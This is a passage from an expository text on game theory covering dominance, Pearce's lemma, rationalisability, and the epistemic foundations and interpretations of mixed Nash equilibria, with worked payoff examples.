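| **Row: R** | 6, 6 | 2, 20 | 2, 0 |
| **Row: B** | 20, 2 | 0, 0 | 0, 5 |
| **Row: Y** | 0, 2 | 5, 0 | 5, 5 |

Neither B nor Y alone dominates R for Row, because R pays more than B if Column plays B or Y, and more than Y if Column plays R. But if Row tosses a coin between B and Y, the average payoff is 10 against R and 2.5 against B or Y, while R pays 6 and 2. The even mix therefore strictly dominates R, as does any mix of B and Y in which Row plays B more than 30% but less than 60% of the time.

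Checking Row's beliefs gives the same result. Let x be the probability that Column plays R. Row expects 2 + 4x from R, 20x from B and 5 − 5x from Y. B beats R when x is above 1/8, and Y beats R when x is below 1/3. Those two ranges cover every x, so no belief supports R. B is the best choice when x is above 1/5, and Y is the best when x is below 1/5.

Pearce (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior and the Problem of Perfection*, proved that in a two-player game with finitely many actions, an action is a best reply to no belief exactly when some pure or mixed strategy strictly dominates it. The easy direction is that a dominated action is never a best reply. If a mixture gives Row a higher payoff than R against each of Column's actions, it also gives a higher average payoff however Row weighs those actions, so R is not a best reply to any belief.

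The other half is more surprising. No belief supports R if something else is better at each belief, and it can be B at one belief and Y at another. The lemma guarantees that one fixed mixture is then better than R at every belief. *Rationalizing dynamic choices* (2025) calls this result the Wald–Pearce lemma because Abraham Wald had published related work in 1949. It describes the key step as going from "for every belief there is a better mixture" to "there is a mixture that is better for every belief".

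The order can be reversed because the problem can be treated as a zero-sum game. A critic picks a belief to make R look as good as possible, and Row picks a mixture to beat R. Row wins the mixture's expected payoff minus R's, and the critic loses the same amount. If R is never a best reply, Row can always win something by picking after the critic. In a zero-sum game, a player who can mix does just as well by picking first, so Row must have a mixture that beats R under every belief. In the example, the critic's best choice is x = 1/5, where B and Y each beat R by 1.2. If Row picks first, a mixture of 36% B and 64% Y beats R by 1.2 whatever Column does.

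The lemma holds only if beliefs can be uncertain. In an example of Apt's, Row gets 2 from A and 0 from B if Column picks X, and 0 from A and 2 from B if Column picks Y. A third action, C, always pays 1. If Row is certain of Column's choice, C is never the best action, although nothing strictly dominates it. If Row thinks X and Y are equally likely, all three actions have an expected payoff of 1, so that one belief supports C.

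If C paid 0.9, the even mix of A and B would strictly dominate it, and no belief would support it. If C paid 1.1, it would be a best reply whenever Row put the chance of X between 0.45 and 0.55. The case in between, where exactly one belief supports C, is exceptional. *Robust Predictions in Games with Rational Inattention* (2023) proves that, for almost all payoffs, an action that nothing strictly dominates is the only best reply to some belief. It is then also the best reply to slightly different beliefs, so its belief set has a positive size.

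### Weak dominance and the chain-store game

One action weakly dominates another if its payoff is never lower and is sometimes higher. A belief can support the dominated action, but only if it rules out every case in which that action would do worse. Goeree and García-Pola illustrate this in *S Equilibrium* (2023) with a game that the economist Reinhard Selten published in 1978. A firm decides whether to enter a market, and the chain store already there decides whether to fight a newcomer or acquiesce.

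| | Incumbent: Fight | Incumbent: Acquiesce |
|---|---|---|
| **Entrant: Stay out** | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| **Entrant: Enter** | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

If the entrant stays out, the incumbent gets 2 either way. If the entrant comes in, acquiescing pays 1 more than fighting. So if the incumbent thinks the chance of entry is q, acquiescing pays q more on average, and only q = 0 supports fighting. The entrant should enter if it thinks the chance of a fight is below 1/3.

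The game has two pure equilibria. In one, the entrant comes in and the incumbent acquiesces. The beliefs that support this fill a third of the square. In the other, the entrant stays out because it expects a fight, and the incumbent plans to fight because it is certain the entrant will stay out. The beliefs that support this form part of one edge of the square, so they have no area. In the remaining two-thirds of the square, the entrant stays out because it fears a fight, but the incumbent would acquiesce, so these choices are not an equilibrium.

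In 1975 Selten had already proposed a way to exclude equilibria like the second one. An equilibrium choice should remain a best reply when the player allows for a tiny chance of the opponent's other actions, as if a hand might tremble. If the incumbent sees even a one in a thousand chance of entry, acquiescing is better, so only the equilibrium with entry meets this condition.

The incumbent's tie comes from the order of moves. In the original story the entrant moves first, and if it stays out, the incumbent never uses its plan for dealing with entry, so its payoff is the same whatever it planned. Such ties almost never occur in payoffs chosen at random, but any game with moves in sequence can produce them when we write it as a table. The plan to fight is also an empty threat, as is a promise to go straight in Chicken from a driver who can still steer.

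Bernheim (1984), in *Rationalizable Strategic Behavior*, argues that a weakly dominated choice is not irrational, because it can make sense for someone who is certain of what others won't do. In his view, such choices look wrong only because the certainty is implausible. That is true of the incumbent, but sometimes the certainty is well founded. In another game in Goeree and Louis's preprint, Row gets 2 from either action if Column picks Left. If Column picks Right, Row gets 0 from Top and 1 from Bottom. Bottom weakly dominates Top, but Left is dominant for Column. If Row knows this and trusts Column to act on it, Row has no reason to avoid Top.

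### Beliefs about a sensible opponent

The incumbent's certainty looks suspicious because we can ask what reason the incumbent has for it. Bernheim and Pearce independently turned that question into a theory of rational choice. Bernheim assumes that each player treats the others' choices as uncertain events and maximises expected payoff given some belief about them. He also assumes that this is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on.

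A choice is rationalisable if it is a best reply to a belief that gives positive probability only to choices the opponent could justify in the same way, and so on through every further justification. To find the rationalisable choices, we first delete each player's choices that are not best replies to any belief about the opponent. We then repeat this in the smaller game, allowing only beliefs about the remaining choices, until there is nothing left to delete. With two players, Pearce's lemma implies that this is equivalent to repeatedly deleting strictly dominated choices.

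In the game with actions R, B and Y, the mix of B and Y rules out R for both players. Neither should then expect the other to play R, so x must be 0. B then gives 0 and Y gives 5, so B is ruled out too. Only Y remains, and both players get 5.

Beliefs alone suggest a very different result. Beliefs about three actions form a triangle, with certainty about one action at each corner. The beliefs that favour B, those with x above 1/5, form a smaller triangle at the R corner. Its sides are 4/5 as long, so it covers 16/25, or 64%, of the whole. The other 36% favour Y. A Row who thinks R, B and Y equally likely expects about 6.67 from B and 3.33 from either of the others. But B is attractive only because of its payoff of 20 against R, which Column has no reason to play.

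As Echenique and Friedenberg (2026) explain in *Iterated Elimination of Dominated Mixed Strategies*, an action that survives one round of deletion is consistent with being rational. An action that survives two is also consistent with believing that the opponent is rational, and each further round adds another layer of belief. In the three-action game, Row needs only the first layer, the belief that Column is rational, to play Y, and doesn't have to be certain of it. Y is the best choice as long as Row thinks Column is at least 80% likely to avoid R.

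Other games need much longer reasoning. In a version of Hotelling's location game that Apt describes, two vendors each choose one of 11 places along a line, with one customer at each place. Customers go to the nearer vendor, and the vendors share any customer equally far from both. Place 2 is always better than place 1, and place 10 is always better than place 11, which rules out the two end places. The next round rules out places 2 and 10, and after five rounds only place 6, in the middle, remains.

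A vendor can justify choosing place 5 by expecting the other vendor to be at place 4. The other would choose 4 if they expected the first to be at 3, and so on down to place 1, which no belief supports. Ruling out place 5 therefore relies on several layers of confidence in the other vendor's reasoning, and real vendors may not think that far. Bernheim himself says we might not expect people to check the consistency of their beliefs beyond a finite number of levels.

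Players can reach rationalisable actions through experience as well as reasoning. Bernheim shows that in a finite game, players who repeatedly choose a best reply to what the others just did eventually play only rationalisable actions. In the three-action game, the best reply to R is B, and the best reply to both B and Y is Y. Two players who start at R therefore move to B, then to Y, and stay there, without considering what the other believes.

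Brandl and Brandt (2026), in *Equilibrium Play Without Mutual Knowledge of Rationality*, replace common knowledge with a condition on which actions seem plausible. They consider rules that pick out plausible actions in a game and in every smaller game within it. If a rule never picks a strictly dominated action, and if plausible actions stay plausible when implausible ones are removed, the rule selects only rationalisable actions. For example, suppose B is plausible in the full three-action game. R is not plausible, because it is strictly dominated, so B should stay plausible when R is removed. But Y strictly dominates B in the smaller game, so B can't be plausible in the full game either.

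The order of deletion doesn't matter in a finite game if we delete only strictly dominated actions, but it can matter if we also delete weakly dominated ones. In an example from Apt, Row gets 1 from Top if Column picks Middle, 1 from Bottom if Column picks Right, and 0 otherwise. Column gets 1 if the choices are Top and Left, and 0 otherwise, so Left weakly dominates both Middle and Right. Row is left with Top if we delete Right first, because Top then weakly dominates Bottom, and with Bottom if we delete Middle first.

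Deleting weakly dominated actions can also remove an equilibrium. Apt adds a third action, Edge, to ordinary matching pennies and gives both players −1 whenever either uses it. The only pure equilibrium is for both to choose Edge, where neither can gain by switching alone. But Edge is weakly dominated for both players, and deleting it leaves matching pennies, which has no pure equilibrium.

A mixture of rationalisable actions can be strictly dominated. In an example from Echenique and Friedenberg, one round of deletion leaves Row with three actions and Column with Left and Centre. Up gives Row 4 against Left and 0 against Centre, Middle gives 0 and 4, and Down always gives 2.1. All three are rationalisable, but no single belief supports both Up and Middle. Tossing a coin between those two gives only 2 on average, so Down strictly dominates the coin toss. Deleting dominated mixtures as well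 as dominated actions can therefore take longer, but Echenique and Friedenberg prove that it never takes more than one extra round.

### Dominance-solvable games with small belief sets

A game is dominance solvable if this deletion leaves each player with one action. The surviving profile is then the only equilibrium. A belief set can fill the whole space of beliefs, as it does in the game with Up and Down, where each player has a dominant strategy from the start. In their 2018 preprint, Goeree and Louis gave "any dominance-solvable game" as an example of this, but the claim is false in general.

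The armoured lorry example is enough to refute the claim. Once we eliminate Swerve for Column, we can eliminate Straight for Row, so the game is dominance solvable, yet only 1/5 of the square of belief pairs supports the equilibrium. The preprint's own three-action game is another counterexample. If 36% of each player's beliefs support Y, only about 13% of belief pairs support the equilibrium in which both play Y, while about 41% lead both players to choose B. Goeree and Louis noted a few pages earlier that most beliefs in the game are "blue", meaning that they favour B.

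Goeree and Louis correct the statement in the 2021 version, where their example is "any game in which all players have a dominant strategy". They also say that the set of beliefs supporting the equilibrium is small in two dominance-solvable games they designed for experiments. In both games, a player should choose the equilibrium action only if they think the chance that the opponent plays R is below a limit, which ranges from 6% to 12% depending on how likely the other two actions are. About 17% of a player's possible beliefs meet this condition, so only about 3% of belief pairs support the equilibrium.

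The new wording still needs a qualification when players have more than two actions. In Goeree and Louis's theory, beliefs belong to the same set only if *all* of a player's actions rank in the same order under each of them. Suppose Y always yields 10, while R yields 5 against Left and 0 against Right, and B yields 0 against Left and 5 against Right. Y is dominant, so every belief supports choosing it. But R ranks second under some beliefs and B ranks second under others, so by their stricter definition no single set contains all the beliefs.

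The original mistake is easy to make because, by the last round of deletion, every remaining belief supports the equilibrium action. Once R is deleted, Y is better than B whatever Row believes about the remaining actions. Deletion narrows the range of beliefs Row may hold, but it doesn't change how many of the original beliefs support Y. A player with a dominant strategy needs to know only their own payoffs, while a player in a dominance-solvable game may also need to know the opponent's payoffs and trust the opponent to act on them. When the belief set is small, a lot depends on that trust.

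### Endless chains of reasons

In chicken, no action is strictly dominated, so there is nothing to delete. As described earlier, Row can justify going straight by expecting Column to swerve because Column expects Row to go straight. This reasoning leads back to Row going straight, so Row can repeat it indefinitely. Row can likewise justify swerving by expecting Column to go straight because Column expects Row to swerve. Each loop describes one of the pure equilibria.

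In matching pennies, a single loop of beliefs justifies all four actions. Row plays Heads when expecting Column to play Heads. Column plays Heads when expecting Row to play Tails. Row plays Tails when expecting Column to play Tails, and Column plays Tails when expecting Row to play Heads, which brings us back to Row's first choice. Every pure profile therefore consists of rationalisable choices, even though the game has no pure equilibrium.

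In a two-by-two game without ties, deletion therefore leaves exactly one profile if either player has a dominant strategy, and all four if neither does. Rationalisability solves twelve of the sixteen payoff patterns described earlier and rules out nothing in the other four, which are the coordination games, chicken and matching pennies.

In larger games, rationalisability can rule out some actions and still leave each player with several. In one of Bernheim's examples, each player has four actions, and the only equilibrium gives each a payoff of 3. A loop of beliefs like the one in matching pennies also justifies two other actions for each player, so only the fourth is not rationalisable. If both players use only the actions in the loop and outguess each other equally often, they average 3.5 each, which both would prefer to the equilibrium payoff.

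A chain of reasons can also go on forever without forming a loop. Bernheim credits Mark Machina with a game in which two players each name a positive whole number. The player with the lower number gets 1, the other loses 1, and both get 0 if the numbers are equal. The only sensible choice is 1. But a player can justify naming 7 by being certain that the opponent will name 8, which the opponent could justify by being certain of 9, and so on. Every number is therefore rationalisable. Bernheim rules out the numbers above 1 with a version of Selten's trembles, in which every number has some small chance of being named. As those chances shrink towards zero, only 1 survives.

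Bernheim concludes that rationality alone does not imply equilibrium. When only one profile is rationalisable, he thinks the case for expecting it is very strong. In other games, predicting an equilibrium means making a psychological claim about what people will find obvious, and he thinks people may be just as likely to try to outsmart each other. This seems right for two strangers who play chicken once, but it applies less well to drivers who can rely on a signal, distinct roles or a shared history.

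### Beliefs about two opponents at once

With three or more players, a belief also has to specify how the opponents' choices are related. *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (2007) distinguishes three forms of belief. A player may expect a definite action from each opponent, assign independent probabilities to each opponent's actions, or assign probabilities to whole combinations of actions. The last form allows the opponents' choices to be correlated and includes independent beliefs as a special case.

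The difference can decide whether a choice has any support. Suppose a spectator watching two drivers play chicken has the following options.

| Spectator's choice | Both go straight | Both swerve | Only one swerves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on a crash | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Bet on both swerving | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Bet that they do the same | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| No bet | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Suppose the spectator thinks the drivers are either both reckless or both timid, with equal probability. Betting that they do the same thing then pays 6 for certain, while either of the more specific bets is worth 5 on average and not betting is worth 4. This correlated belief therefore supports the first bet.

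No independent belief makes betting on the same action the best choice. If each driver is equally likely to go straight or swerve, the chance of a match is 1/2, so the bet is worth 3 and not betting is better. If the spectator believes that both drivers will probably go straight, a match is more likely, but betting on a crash becomes the better choice once that belief is slightly stronger. The bet on the same action beats both specific bets only if neither a crash nor a double swerve accounts for more than 60% of the chance of a match. With independent choices, this keeps the chance of a match below about 51%, so the bet is worth at most about 3.03, which is still less than not betting.

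No mixture of the other options strictly dominates this bet, although no independent belief supports it. Pearce's lemma therefore fails for three players if beliefs must be independent, but holds if they can be correlated. *The Many Faces of Rationalizability* accordingly limits the version about an opponent's mixed strategy to two-player games. The size of a belief set also depends on which beliefs we allow. A correlated belief about the drivers requires three numbers and an independent one only two, so the independent beliefs form a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional space of correlated beliefs. The beliefs that support the bet fill a solid region of that space, and none of them lies on the surface.

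Bernheim allows only independent beliefs, so with more than two players his theory can rule out actions that would survive the deletion of strictly dominated ones. He argues that players who choose separately can't affect each other's choices, and that any communication between them should be part of the game. But the spectator's belief can be correlated even if neither driver influences the other. If both learned from the same reckless instructor, seeing one go straight would be evidence that the other will too. A spectator who knows of such a connection has good reason to hold a correlated belief, though independence is a reasonable assumption about strangers with nothing in common. Bernheim accepts that his assumption is easy to relax.

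## What a mixed equilibrium says about beliefs

A choice is rationalisable if some suitable belief supports it, whereas in equilibrium the players' beliefs must also be correct. In a pure equilibrium, a correct belief is about the action the other player takes. It is less clear what a correct belief is about in a mixed equilibrium, because it is hard to see why anyone would mix in the required way.

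In the running matching-pennies game, Row's equilibrium strategy is to show Heads exactly one time in six. But against Column's equilibrium mix, Row would do just as well by showing Heads one time in five, or always. If Row shows Heads one time in five, Tails is worth 1 to Column and Heads 0.8, so Column shows Tails every time. The equilibrium therefore depends on Row keeping to an exact proportion that makes no difference to Row's own expected payoff.

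Game theorists have explained mixed equilibria in several ways. Players may randomise deliberately, or they may have small reasons for their choices that their opponents can't see. The mix may also describe what the opponent believes the player will do, rather than what the player does.

### Randomising on purpose

In lecture notes from 2001, Osborne and Ariel Rubinstein describe deliberate randomising as the naive interpretation of a mixed strategy. They accept that people sometimes do it, as when poker players bluff, governments audit taxpayers or some shops offer discounts at random. But people usually randomise to influence what others do. A tax authority wants taxpayers to know its audit rate and cares what that rate is, whereas a player in a mixed equilibrium is indifferent between all the available mixes.

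Fear of being predicted is a more promising reason for Column to mix. Suppose Row will learn Column's probabilities before choosing, but not which side Column will show. If Column shows Heads with a probability p above 5/6, Row shows Heads and Column gets 5(1 − p) on average, which is less than 5/6. If p is below 5/6, Row shows Tails and Column gets p on average, which is also less than 5/6. Column therefore does best with p = 5/6, the equilibrium mix.

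Fear of discovery doesn't explain Row's equilibrium mix. If Column will learn Row's probabilities, Row should show Heads slightly more than one time in six. Column then shows Tails, and Row gets almost 25/6 instead of 5/6. In chicken, a driver whose plan will become known should plan to go straight for certain, as in the steering-wheel trick. So across the two games, fear of discovery explains the equilibrium mix of only one of the four players.

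Philip Reny and Arthur Robson (2004), in *Reinterpreting Mixed Strategy Equilibria*, keep the idea of concealment but let players differ in the probability they privately assign to the opponent finding out their mix. They show that, for almost all two-player games, this enlarged game has an equilibrium as close as we like to any given equilibrium of the original, and nearly every possible player in it has a strictly best strategy. Differences between players explain much of this result, and can produce it even when no player fears discovery.

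### Small private preferences

Harsanyi (1973), in *Games with randomly disturbed payoffs*, started from the fact that a payoff table never includes everything a player cares about. Suppose Row gets a small extra payoff a from showing Heads, and Column gets a small extra payoff b from showing Heads. Each player knows their own extra payoff but not the other's. They know only that the other's is equally likely to lie anywhere between −ε and ε, and that it is unrelated to their own.

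Before the extra payoffs, Tails is better for Row by 5 − 6p and for Column by 6q − 1. Row therefore shows Heads when a is greater than 5 − 6p, and Column when b is greater than 6q − 1. For the beliefs to be correct, q must equal the chance that a exceeds Row's cutoff, and p the chance that b exceeds Column's:

q = (ε − 5 + 6p) / 2ε and p = (ε + 1 − 6q) / 2ε.

Solving these together gives q = (ε² − 2ε + 3) / (2ε² + 18), and p follows from either equation.

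| Largest extra payoff, ε | Row shows Heads if a exceeds | Chance Row shows Heads | Column shows Heads if b exceeds | Chance Column shows Heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 10% | −0.4 | 70% |
| 0.1 | 0.069 | 15.6% | −0.064 | 82.2% |
| 0.01 | 0.0067 | 16.6% | −0.0066 | 83.2% |
| Original mixed equilibrium | | 16.7% | | 83.3% |

When ε is 0.1, Row believes that Column will show Heads with probability 0.822. At that belief, Tails is better by 0.069 before the extra payoff, so Row shows Heads only when the extra payoff from Heads is more than 0.069. This happens 15.6% of the time, which matches Column's belief. Neither player randomizes, though each player's choices look like mixing to the opponent. Except exactly at a cutoff, each player strictly prefers the choice they make.

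This process is called purification because it replaces a mixed strategy with pure ones. Harsanyi proved that it works for every equilibrium in almost all finite games, and not only with uniform extra payoffs. In chicken, extra payoffs of up to 0.1 for going straight give an equilibrium in which Row goes straight 88.3% of the time and Column 78.5%, close to the original 8/9 and 4/5. The two pure equilibria also remain, because extra payoffs this small can't reverse a strict preference.

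The theorem explains why players with the right beliefs would choose in the right proportions, but not how they come to have those beliefs. When ε is 0.1, Row's private taste affects the choice only if p is between about 0.817 and 0.85. Below that range every Row shows Tails, and above it every Row shows Heads. When ε is 0.01, the range shrinks to about 0.832 to 0.835, so beliefs have to be more precise when private differences are smaller.

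The proportions are also sensitive to changes in taste. Osborne and Rubinstein describe a manager whose decisions depend on what he had for breakfast, so a change in the price of eggs could upset the equilibrium. Their example concerns private information that doesn't affect payoffs, and they object that people usually have reasons for what they do. Harsanyi's players do have reasons, but their behaviour can be just as fragile. If ε is 0.1 and Row's liking for Heads rises by 0.05 without Column noticing, Row shows Heads 41% of the time instead of 15.6%.

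Harsanyi also needs the private payoffs to be independent. If both players' moods depend on the weather, a Row who feels like showing Heads has some evidence that Column does too. In 1982, Roy Radner and Robert Rosenthal gave an example of the difficulty. Two people play ordinary matching pennies after each sees a number that doesn't affect the payoffs. The first player's number is never higher than the second's. In equilibrium, for almost every number a player might see, that player must think the opponent is equally likely to show either side. No rule that picks a side according to the number can produce those beliefs.

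Finally, "almost all games" excludes some important ones, including many in which players move in turn. In the chain-store equilibrium without entry, the incumbent's plan to fight doesn't affect its payoff, so even a tiny private preference determines whether it keeps that plan. If the incumbent is equally likely to lean either way, it plans to fight half the time. That is enough to keep the entrant out, but in the original equilibrium the incumbent always plans to fight.

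### The mix as the opponent's uncertainty

In the remaining explanation, a mixed strategy describes the opponent's uncertainty about what a player will do, rather than what the player does. Row picks Heads or Tails for whatever reason, and "Heads with probability 1/6" means that Column assigns probability 1/6 to Row picking Heads. Aumann took this view in his 1987 paper on correlated equilibrium. Rubinstein (1991), in *Comments on the Interpretation of Game Theory*, similarly argues that an equilibrium strategy includes both a plan of action and the considerations that make the plan a good one.

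This removes the puzzle about indifference. The probability 1/6 comes from Column's payoffs, which makes sense if it is Column's belief rather than Row's policy. If Row thinks that Column is rational and might show either side, those beliefs imply that Column is indifferent, and the only belief that makes Column indifferent is q = 1/6. Row doesn't need to keep Column indifferent, or even to know about Column's indifference, when choosing.

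Equilibrium now predicts much less. As Osborne and Rubinstein point out, it implies only that each player chooses some best reply to the equilibrium beliefs. In matching pennies, either side of the coin is a best reply for both players, so all four outcomes are consistent with equilibrium, as is a crash in chicken. The equilibrium doesn't imply that Row will show Heads a sixth of the time over many rounds unless we also assume that Column's belief matches how often Row actually does.

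### What the players must know

If a mixed equilibrium is a pair of beliefs, we can ask what would lead two players to hold them. *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (Aumann and Brandenburger, 1995) gives the best-known answer. Aumann and Brandenburger first observe that if each player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows what the other will do, their choices form a Nash equilibrium. In chicken, if Row knows that Column will go straight and Column knows that Row will swerve, each is choosing a best reply. Neither has to think the other is rational, so Row may believe that Column is going straight out of stupidity.

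Knowing what the other player will do is a lot to ask, and in matching pennies it is impossible for two rational players, since one of them would always want to change. Aumann and Brandenburger's main theorem for two players therefore asks for knowledge of each other's beliefs, which they call conjectures. It has three premises:

- Each player knows both players' payoffs.
- Both players are rational, and each knows this.
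- Each player knows the other's conjecture.

If all three hold, the two conjectures form a Nash equilibrium in which Row's mix is Column's conjecture about Row, and Column's mix is Row's conjecture about Column. "Knowing" something here means giving it probability 1. The knowledge is mutual, which is much weaker than common knowledge, because neither player needs to know that the other knows these things. An earlier theorem by Tommy Tan and Sérgio Werlang (1988) assumed common knowledge of all three.

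Suppose Row gives positive probability to Column showing Heads. Row knows Column's payoffs and conjecture, and knows that Column is rational. Heads must therefore be a best reply to Column's conjecture, because Row knows that a rational Column won't play anything else. The same is true of every action either player thinks possible for the other. So each conjecture puts probability only on best replies to the other conjecture, which is what makes a pair of mixed strategies an equilibrium.

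Suppose that in matching pennies each player thinks the other is equally likely to show either side, and each knows that the other thinks so. Row can work out that Column expects 2.5 from Tails and 0.5 from Heads, so Column will show Tails. This contradicts Row's belief that Column is equally likely to show either side. A similar contradiction arises for every pair of beliefs except p = 5/6 and q = 1/6. In chicken, three pairs avoid it: p = 1 and q = 0, p = 0 and q = 1, and the thresholds p = 4/5 and q = 8/9.

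Even if both players are rational and know each other's beliefs, those beliefs may not form an equilibrium if the players don't know that they are both rational. Suppose Column is certain that Row will go straight, while Row thinks Column is equally likely to go straight or swerve, and each knows the other's belief. Column swerves and Row goes straight, and both choices are rational. These choices form an equilibrium, but the beliefs don't, because Row allows a 50% chance that Column will go straight against Column's own interest. In matching pennies, the beliefs can form an equilibrium even when the choices don't, for example when both players show Tails.

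### Three or more players

With three players, two may disagree about the third, and one may think the other two's choices are correlated. Aumann and Brandenburger therefore need stronger premises. The players must still know each other's payoffs and that everyone is rational. Their conjectures must now be common knowledge, and they must have a common prior, the shared starting probabilities that Aumann's theorem on correlated equilibrium also assumes. For each player, the others then agree about what that player will do, and these conjectures form a Nash equilibrium.

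Otherwise, as one of their examples shows, a player can hold the equilibrium belief about each opponent and still not make the equilibrium choice. Rowena and Colin play ordinary matching pennies, and a third player, Matt, chooses West or East. East always pays Matt 2. West pays him 3 if the coins match and 0 if they don't. In equilibrium the coins match half the time, so West is worth 1.5 and Matt chooses East. But suppose Matt thinks that each coin is equally likely to show either side and that there is a 3/4 chance they match. West is then worth 2.25 to him, so he chooses West.

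Aumann and Brandenburger construct a situation in which Matt has good grounds for that belief. The three players share a common prior, their rationality is common knowledge, and they know one another's conjectures. They all agree that each coin is equally likely to show either side and that Matt will choose West. These beliefs still don't form an equilibrium, because Matt believes the two coins are correlated. He could not believe this if the conjectures were common knowledge.

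### Can players know each other's beliefs?

Most doubts about the theorem concern its third premise. Aumann and Brandenburger admit that it is hard to know what someone else thinks, but they give the example of a woman buying a car, though they don't want to make too much of it. She knows that the salesman has statistics on how customers bargain and knows what they show, so she knows what he believes about her. He may not realise that she knows, in which case the knowledge is mutual but not common.

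The example works best for people who belong to large groups with a public record. Even then, the record must already show equilibrium behaviour. If it showed both sides of the matching-pennies game choosing Heads half the time, and everyone trusted it, every Column would show Tails and the record would be a bad guide to the next round. The theorem shows which beliefs players could still hold once those beliefs were known, but it doesn't explain how players would arrive at them. In chicken, the drivers couldn't work out from the three premises which of the three pairs of beliefs to hold.

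Ismail (2022), in *Mutual knowledge of rationality and correct beliefs in n-person games*, asks whether players could arrive at a common prior by themselves. He assumes that they are rational and that their beliefs will prove correct when the game is played. He proves that players can know both of these things about each other in two-player zero-sum games, but that this is logically impossible in some other games. The survey *Rationality and knowledge in game theory* also finds such justifications of Nash equilibrium unsatisfactory, partly because of doubts about the common prior.

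Another dispute is about how much knowledge the theorems require. Aumann and Brandenburger stressed that common knowledge plays a smaller role in Nash equilibrium than people had supposed. Polak (1997), in *Epistemic conditions for Bayesian Nash equilibrium, and common knowledge of rationality*, replied that in games of complete information, where the payoffs are common knowledge, Aumann and Brandenburger's conditions also imply common knowledge of rationality. Polak published a short version of the argument in 1999.

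The reason is easiest to see when the conjectures are common knowledge too, as the theorem for three or more players requires. Everyone can then check that each action anyone expects is a best reply to the conjecture of the player who would take it. Everyone also knows that everyone else can check this, and so on, so rationality is common knowledge as well. The theorems still hold despite Polak's point, because common knowledge of rationality is a consequence here, not a premise. But someone who rejects common knowledge of rationality as unrealistic can't accept these conditions in its place.

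### One belief for every action in use

The proof of the two-player theorem depends on a single conjecture making all of a player's possible actions best replies. Rationalisability is a weaker requirement because a different belief can justify each action. Row can justify Heads by expecting Heads, and Tails by expecting Tails. For both actions to be possible under the theorem, Row must believe p = 5/6, since no other belief makes both best replies.

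Jonathan Weinstein stated the general rule in *Best-Reply Sets* (2020). For any set of a player's actions in a two-player game, a single belief about the opponent makes all of them best replies if and only if some strategy that gives positive probability to exactly those actions is undominated. This follows from applying Pearce's lemma to mixed strategies, because a mixture is a best reply to a belief exactly when every action in it is one.

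In Echenique and Friedenberg's example, Up gives Row 4 against Left and 0 against Centre, Middle gives 0 and 4, and Down always gives 2.1. If Row believes the chance of Left is 0.525, Up and Down each have an expected payoff of 2.1 and Middle has 1.9, so Row can mix Up and Down. If Row believes the chance is 0.475, Row can mix Middle and Down. No belief supports both Up and Middle, so every strategy that uses both is strictly dominated, however rarely it uses one of them. For example, choosing Up 99% of the time and Middle 1% gives 3.96 against Left and 0.04 against Centre, while choosing Up 98% of the time and Down 2% gives more against each, 3.962 and 0.042.

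### Equilibrium without knowing that the opponent is rational

Brandl and Brandt use Weinstein's lemma to reach equilibrium without assuming that players know anything about each other's rationality or conjectures. Their rules for picking out plausible actions must again satisfy the condition they call *inheritance*, that plausible actions stay plausible when we remove implausible ones.

For equilibrium, they strengthen the other requirement, that no plausible action is strictly dominated. Their stronger condition, *rationality*, requires a single belief that supports all of a player's plausible actions. Under the original requirement, each action could be supported by a different belief. Rationality is still a condition on each player separately.

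The two conditions, inheritance and rationality, lead to a Nash equilibrium. If only Column's implausible actions are removed from a game, Row's plausible actions remain plausible by inheritance. By rationality, a single belief supports all of them, and it can only be about Column's plausible actions, since no others are left. Removing only Row's implausible actions from the original game likewise gives a belief about Row's plausible actions that supports all of Column's. Each belief puts probability only on best replies to the other, so together they form a Nash equilibrium. In almost all two-player games, the plausible actions are exactly the actions used in that equilibrium.

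Brandl and Brandt work through a small coordination game in which three solutions meet both conditions, and chicken also has three. Each driver's plausible actions could be Straight, Swerve or both, which gives nine combinations. Suppose Straight is the only plausible action for both drivers. If we remove Row's option to swerve, Column does better by swerving, so Straight is no longer plausible for Column and inheritance fails. Similar checks leave only the two pure equilibria and the case in which both actions are plausible for both drivers. The conditions don't determine which of these three the drivers will settle on.

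In matching pennies, only one of the nine possibilities meets the conditions, the one in which both actions are plausible for both players. If Tails were the only plausible action for both players, removing Row's Heads would leave Column certain to face Tails, and Column would switch to Heads. The other seven possibilities fail in a similar way. The conditions give a unique solution whenever the game and every smaller game within it have only one equilibrium each. This is true of the running matching-pennies game, the prisoner's dilemma, and almost all two-player zero-sum games.

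The solution specifies which actions players use but not how often they use them. In matching pennies, it is consistent with Row showing Heads 1% or 99% of the time, and it excludes nothing that rationalisability allows. The two theories differ in larger games, such as the following zero-sum game, in which Column pays Row the amount shown.

| | Column: Left | Column: Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Row: A** | 4 | 0 |
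| **Row: B** | 3 | 2 |
| **Row: C** | 0 | 4 |

Row's best reply is A if the probability that Column plays Left is above 2/3, B if it is between 2/5 and 2/3, and C if it is below 2/5. Column prefers Right if Row plays A or B, and Left if Row plays C. Every action is rationalisable, but Row uses only B and C in equilibrium. Brandl and Brandt's conditions also rule out A. No belief supports both A and C, because they are equally good only when the probability of Left is 1/2, and B is then better, worth 2.5 rather than 2. If C isn't plausible, Column should always play Right, and A is Row's worst action against Right.

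But if Row has watched Column play Left nine times in ten, A is worth 3.6 and B only 2.9, so it would be odd to call A implausible. Brandl and Brandt regard excluding such actions as a limit on how far a player can exploit an opponent who doesn't play the equilibrium. That seems right only if the two players already agree on what is plausible.

Inheritance supplies much of that shared view. Brandl and Brandt point out that a rule can satisfy rationality but violate inheritance, as when each player chooses a best reply to the belief that the opponent's actions are all equally likely. In matching pennies, this rule makes both players show Tails. If we remove Row's Heads, Column switches to Heads, so Column's original choice depended on an action the rule treats as implausible. Inheritance prevents this, so players' beliefs must agree with the rule about what the opponent might do. This assumption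 is weaker than knowing the opponent's exact conjecture, but it goes well beyond each player being rational.

Outside zero-sum games, meeting both conditions can also be impossible. Brandl and Brandt give an example with four actions for Row and three for Column. The full game has a single equilibrium, but two of the smaller games within it impose conflicting requirements on a third. Their argument doesn't extend to three or more players either, for the same reasons that Aumann and Brandenburger had to add premises.

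### Players with a range of beliefs

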